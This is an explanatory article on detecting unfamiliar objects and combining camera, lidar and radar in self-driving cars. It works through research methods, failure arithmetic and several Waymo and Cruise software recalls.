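In *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026) look for an unusual kind of disagreement between sensors, because sensors can also disagree about familiar objects. Their network has a classifier for each modality and a fused classifier.

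1. On familiar data, they fit a simple formula for each class that predicts the fused logit from the separate logits. It has one weight for each modality and a constant.
2. For a new input, they use the formula to predict the fused logits, and convert both the predicted and the actual logits into confidences.
3. The distance between the two sets of confidences is the new score.

In a car, for example, the camera's classifier might give a logit of 4 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist, while the lidar's gives 0 and 2. If the formula for both classes is 0.6 × camera + 0.4 × lidar, the predicted fused logits are 2.4 and 0.8, which give a confidence of 0.83 in pedestrian. If the fused classifier also gives about 0.83, the score, which is the distance between the predicted and actual class probabilities, is close to zero even though the sensors disagree. If it gives 0.30, the score is 0.75 and the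 input looks unfamiliar.

On familiar HMDB51 clips, the correlation between predicted and actual fused outputs was 0.998. It was still at least 0.916 in networks that mix the modalities earlier, so the method isn't limited to networks that join them at the end.

The full method adds a feature distance and the fused logits. If s is the new score and r the feature distance, both rescaled to the range of the logits, and A is the sum of the exponentials of the fused logits, then

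OOD score = (exp(s) + exp(r)) / (A + exp(s) + exp(r)).

A confident fused prediction makes A large and lowers the score.

Doorenbos and colleagues tested a classifier trained on 229 Kinetics-600 actions against clips from four other collections. Their method had an average FPR95 of 39.7%, compared with 45.9% for the best earlier method on the same trained network. Most of the gain came from UCF101, where FPR95 fell from 52.6% to 37.6%. On the other three collections it fell by 2 to 4 points, and on two of those a different earlier method had a lower FPR95 than theirs. When the OOD clips came from the same collections as the familiar ones, the average fell only from 44.4% to 43.1%.

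It is also unclear how much comparing predictions contributes. Adding the comparison to the feature distance and the logits lowered FPR95 from 41.7% to 41.6% with clips from HAC, the smallest of the four gains, and from 64.8% to 64.0% with withheld Kinetics-600 actions.

Plain disagreement between the modalities was a weak signal. On its own, it had an FPR95 16.0 points higher than the new comparison for HMDB51 clips and 9.9 points higher for withheld Kinetics-600 actions. The averages of 0.63 and 1.42 are compatible with this because they came from a classifier trained on a different collection, and two groups with different averages can still overlap heavily.

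These results are limited evidence about separate sensors, because software calculates optical flow from the video, so both modalities depend on one camera and a fogged lens spoils both. Doorenbos and colleagues include one test that adds depth measurements. They trained a classifier on colour and depth images of objects from half of 50 categories and treated the other half as OOD. Their method's AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.974 for the best earlier method. They call this object detection, but the network only classifies, so the test doesn't cover objects that a detector would miss.

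Little driving research addresses this gap. The 2025 review by Li, Kang and colleagues lists all of its sensor fusion works under industrial inspection as well, and none under autonomous driving.

### Fused confidence with one corrupted sensor

Fused confidence doesn't always fall when one sensor goes bad. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, found that the confidence of existing multimodal classifiers can rise when some modalities are corrupted, because the classifiers tend to base it on only part of the input. They propose a training rule under which removing a modality should never raise confidence.

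In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the fused confidence fell below that of at least one single-modality classifier more often when the fused prediction was wrong, by 22 to 52 percentage points across four action-video datasets. Their training method penalises such drops. If one modality has a confidence of 0.9, the other 0.6 and the fused prediction 0.7, the penalty is half of 0.9 − 0.7, or 0.1.

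With two sensors, both rules push the fused prediction to be at least as confident as the more confident sensor. This is reasonable when both sensors provide useful evidence. But suppose a fogged camera reports a car with 0.95 confidence while a healthy lidar reports a pedestrian with 0.7. The fused prediction should be less confident than the camera's, but both rules would penalise the network for this.

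Liu and colleagues reply that the network can also reduce the penalty by lowering the misleading sensor's confidence. It can learn this only from conflicts that occur in training. They therefore create some by swapping 32 to 256 features from one modality with features from the other, and train the network to assign low confidence to the result.

They tested this on camera and lidar data from SemanticKITTI, where the network assigns a class to each lidar point. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, the share of wrong predictions accepted fell from 55.5% to 52.5%. These were errors on known classes, not on unfamiliar objects.

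Another test corrupted the video but not the optical flow. Under most of the five corruptions, the method was better than the alternatives at giving wrong predictions lower confidence than correct ones. This doesn't establish that confidence fell when the video got worse.

### Common causes

Two mediocre sensors would be very good together if their misses were independent. For example, if a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. But if a condition such as dense fog also blinds both sensors in one case in 1,000, the joint miss rate rises to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.11%, eleven times as high.

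| Number of sensors | All miss her, independent errors | All miss her, with the shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

Fog raises each sensor's miss rate only from 1% to 1.1%, so its effect would be hard to see in a test of either sensor alone. This is the main reason single-sensor results can't establish how safe the combination is. The table also shows that a third sensor with the same weakness barely lowers the joint miss rate. A radar that works normally in fog and misses 1% of pedestrians would lower it from 0.11% to about 0.001%.

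Even without a shared fault, two sensors can miss the same object more often than their average miss rates suggest. Suppose half of all pedestrians are easy to detect and each sensor misses 0.1% of them, while the other half are small or partly hidden and each sensor misses 1.9%. Each sensor misses 1% on average, and the two sensors' misses are independent within each group. But both sensors miss the same pedestrian in 0.018% of cases, almost twice the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the averages.

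The strongest reason to assume that subsystems fail independently is that it makes testing practical. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calculates that validating a complete driving system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. If failures are independent, two subsystems that each fail in one hour out of 32,000 will both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours, so developers could test each one separately in tens of thousands of hours.

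The paper assumes only approximate independence, and it discusses fog, heavy rain and snow as apparent shared causes of camera and lidar errors. These conditions can cause different errors in each sensor, since fog hides objects from a camera but gives a lidar false echoes from droplets. But fog also removes a lidar's distant echoes, so both sensors can miss the same distant car. The reduction in test hours is real only if the developers know that no shared cause blinds both subsystems more than about once in a billion hours, which they can't learn by testing the subsystems separately.

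Whether single-sensor results hold after fusion depends on the system's architecture as well as the weather. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) distinguishes overlapping sensors from independent channels. If a car needs camera, lidar and radar together to build its picture of the road, the sensors overlap but are not independent channels. The paper recommends two channels, each of which can keep the car driving safely if the other is temporarily unavailable.

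Neural networks may fail on the same inputs even when they are in separate channels. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reports preliminary experiments, some with three-dimensional digits seen from different directions, and concludes that networks don't necessarily make independent errors even when they use different data. The paper says this doesn't directly apply to sensors as different as camera, lidar and radar. But detectors for those sensors can share training labels, so they may all have learned to treat unlabelled kangaroos as background.

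Possenti and colleagues add software and calibration faults, such as delayed data and misaligned sensors. Giving more weight to the sensor that seems better does not correct a misalignment.

### Covariance intersection

There is a partial remedy for position errors that may be correlated. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, combines two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂ as follows:

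1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P × (w × x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/P₂)

The filter uses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that minimizes the combined variance P. The ordinary Kalman combination gives both estimates full weight, as if w and 1 − w were both 1.

In the first pedestrian example, the Kalman combination halved the variance of her distance from 0.0576 to 0.0288 m², while covariance intersection left it unchanged. The true variance of the average is 0.0576 × (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the errors. The Kalman value is therefore correct if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), and the covariance intersection value is correct if they are identical (ρ = 1). In general, covariance intersection doesn't understate the variance as long as neither input does, whatever the correlation.

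The method is more useful when the sensors have different strengths. The table gives variances in square metres for a position on a map, and the formulas for such a position use matrices.

| Estimate | Sideways | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.01 | 4 |
| Radar alone | 1 | 0.04 |
| Kalman combination | 0.0099 | 0.040 |
| Covariance intersection (w = 0.5) | 0.020 | 0.079 |

The stated variances from covariance intersection are twice those from the Kalman combination, but the fused estimate is still far better overall than either sensor's alone. The larger variances widen the gate, which may then admit a detection from a neighbouring target.

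The guarantee holds only if the stated variances are not too small for the actual errors. In the earlier example, where one sensor was wrong by 2.5 metres but had a stated variance of 0.04 m², covariance intersection with equal weights would give the same 1.25-metre error as the Kalman filter. If both sensors miss the pedestrian, there are no estimates to combine.

### A towed truck and an articulated bus

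On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the Waymo car's lane. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision caused injuries.

Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), submitted to NHTSA, describes the defect as an incorrect prediction of a towed vehicle's motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the towed vehicle and the vehicle towing it.

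Neither document mentions a missed detection or a faulty sensor. If the car had already measured the pickup's position correctly, another sensor would mainly have confirmed it. The second collision illustrates a common cause. Another car from the same fleet, with its own working sensors, approached the pickup minutes later and made the same mistake.

An OOD score for each object would probably not have helped either, because pickups and tow trucks are both familiar and only the way they moved together was unusual. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that checks on single frames can miss wrong forecasts, and they monitor the prediction errors directly.

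Guo and Su use CUSUM, a running total that rises when the error exceeds an allowance and never falls below zero. In their data, errors cluster around a low or a high level, depending on the situation. Suppose forecasts are typically wrong by 0.3 metres on a straight road and by 1.5 metres at junctions. With a single allowance of 1 metre, the typical error at a junction pushes the total towards an alarm, while an error that triples to 0.9 metres on the straight road adds nothing. Their method works out which level applies and adapts its threshold. They report shorter detection delays and fewer false alarms on large trajectory datasets. The recall documents don't include the car's forecasts, so it is unknown whether the method would have reacted in time in Phoenix.

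In the second case, on 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which Cruise submitted, the car first perceived both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the system treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

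Another sensor on the same car would probably also have had its view of the bus's front section blocked. A roadside camera might have seen it. But the car didn't need to see the front section to avoid the crash, because it hit the rear section, which was in view and slowing down. The system gave too much weight to a prediction about the front section, which it could not observe.

This risk comes with a sensible design, since a tracker should not delete an object merely because something hides it. But the hidden object's predicted variance should grow with every frame, so that a few direct measurements of the rear section soon outweigh an assumption about the front.

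Both recalls show that a car with several sensors can fail in a rare situation. In *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, Weißenberg (2026) attributes this weakness to both Tesla's camera-only cars and multi-sensor cars such as Waymo's. Because the recalls concerned prediction, they don't show how often an extra sensor prevents a collision.

### Combining thresholds

Suppose the camera and the lidar each have an OOD detector that flags 5% of familiar objects and 80% of unfamiliar ones. The system can flag an object when either detector does, or only when both do.

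| Rule | False flags, independent | Unfamiliar objects caught, independent | Possible range of false flags | Possible range caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 9.75% | 96% | 5–10% | 80–100% |
| Both | 0.25% | 64% | 0–5% | 60–80% |

The ranges cover every possible dependence between the detectors. If the detectors always make the same mistakes, the "either" and "both" rules each flag 5% of familiar objects and 80% of unfamiliar ones, so the second detector adds nothing. If their errors are independent and they check 300 familiar objects a second, the "either" rule produces about 29 false flags a second and the "both" rule produces about 0.75.

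If two detectors each falsely flag at most 2.5% of familiar objects, a system that flags an object when either detector does will falsely flag at most 5% of them, however the detectors' errors are related. There is no similar guarantee for the share of unfamiliar objects the system catches.

For a fair comparison, the next table sets the thresholds so that every rule has an overall false-flag rate of 5%. It assumes normally distributed scores with independent noise. An unfamiliar object shifts a detector's score by 2.49 standard deviations, which gives the original 80% detection rate at a 5% false-flag rate.

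| Rule | Object unfamiliar to both sensors | Object unfamiliar to the camera only |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's detector alone | 80% | 80% |
| Either detector flags | 91% | 71% |
| Both detectors flag | 92% | 21% |
| Sum of the two scores exceeds a threshold | 97% | 55% |

This is the best case for combining sensors. For objects that score as unusual on both sensors, adding the scores before applying a threshold catches 97%, because the sum reflects how unusual each score is and not just whether it passes a threshold. Correlated noise reduces the benefit, and with a correlation of 0.5, the sum catches 89%.

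When an object is unfamiliar only in the camera data, every combination of the two detectors does worse than the camera detector alone. This might happen with a person in a costume, if the lidar measures an ordinary human shape. An engineer therefore has to decide which kinds of unfamiliar object matter most before choosing a combination rule, and should test the complete rule instead of calculating its performance from the two separate results.

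The calculation also assumes that both sensors have detected the object. In the earlier example, a detector put boxes on only 40 of 100 unknown objects. If each sensor independently detects 40% of unknown objects and flags 80% of those, it flags 32% of all unknown objects. The "either" rule then catches 54% of them instead of 96%, and the "both" rule catches 10% instead of 64%.

Misses also vary with the type of object. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, recorded which sensors detected each of about 400,000 labelled objects in three driving datasets. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks. A rule that accepts an object only if the lidar confirms it would therefore discard about one cone in six. Detection also depended more on the lidar behind the car than in front of it, so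 a single rule is unlikely to suit every direction.

### Responding to a flag

A tracker could apply a flag to the existence probability, the measurement variance R or the class. This makes the fourth premise plausible, but the right response depends on what caused the flag.

| Response | Real but unfamiliar object | False object | Known object, wrong position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the detection | Loses the obstacle | Correct | Loses the measurement |
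| Raise R | Keeps the wrong class and follows the object slowly | Keeps the false object | Correct |
| Keep it as an unknown obstacle | Correct | May brake for nothing | Keeps the wrong position |

Dropping flagged detections is the most dangerous choice, because a wrongly flagged detection can still be of a real object. In the earlier calculation, only about one flag in 3,400 was correct. The rest were on familiar objects, which would have been removed from the tracker's input. If the tracker also counts each dropped detection as a miss, two in a row are enough to delete a pedestrian's track.

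If hitting a real obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as braking for a false one, ignoring a flagged object makes sense only if the probability that it exists is below about 0.1%. An OOD score can't show that the probability is that low, since it measures how unusual the object looks rather than whether it exists.

Raising R is the right response when blur or condensation makes the measured position uncertain. It helps little when the detector locates a kangaroo accurately but labels it a cyclist. The larger R makes the track lag behind the animal, and the tracker still predicts the animal's motion with a cyclist model.

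Keeping the detection as an unknown obstacle avoids both problems if the tracker also keeps the object's earlier positions. The tracker can predict the object's motion from its measured speed, with a variance that grows quickly because the motion of an unknown object is hard to predict. It should not assume, as Uber's software did in Tempe, that unknown objects stand still.

The tracker should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the OOD score only restates the detector's low confidence, that confidence has already reduced the existence probability, and the score should not reduce it again.

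In feature-level fusion, an out-of-distribution flag on the fused box doesn't identify the sensor or the cause, and by then the network has already mixed the doubtful data with the good. A flag on one sensor's input lets the system reduce that sensor's weight before fusion, but only if the network can work without that sensor.

### Collisions despite a detection

Several Waymo recalls show that detecting a hazard does not ensure that the car avoids it. In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur if the perception system gave a pole a low "damage score", the map showed no hard road edge beside it, the pole stood in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby made the car keep away. The car could perceive a pole and still not treat it as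 something to avoid. Waymo changed the software and the map.

In another recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* attributes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers to how the system detected the object or how it responded. A better OOD score might have helped with a detection problem but not with a response problem.

In the clearest case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving where floods on faster roads were more likely. This reduces the number of floods the cars encounter, but the software that decides how to respond to one still needs a permanent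 fix.

Stopping for every flag would be dangerous too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, which concerns Cruise, warns that unexpected braking raises the risk of a rear-end collision when another road user follows closely. It lists the system's wrong response to a perceived risk ahead as one cause of such braking.

Braking gently at first can reduce both risks. A car travelling at 15 metres a second that brakes at 2 m/s² for one second slows to 13 metres a second, and in that time its sensors can collect ten more frames. If it then has to brake at 6 m/s², it needs 14 metres to stop instead of 19. But the car still has to stop if the hazard remains, as the flood water did.
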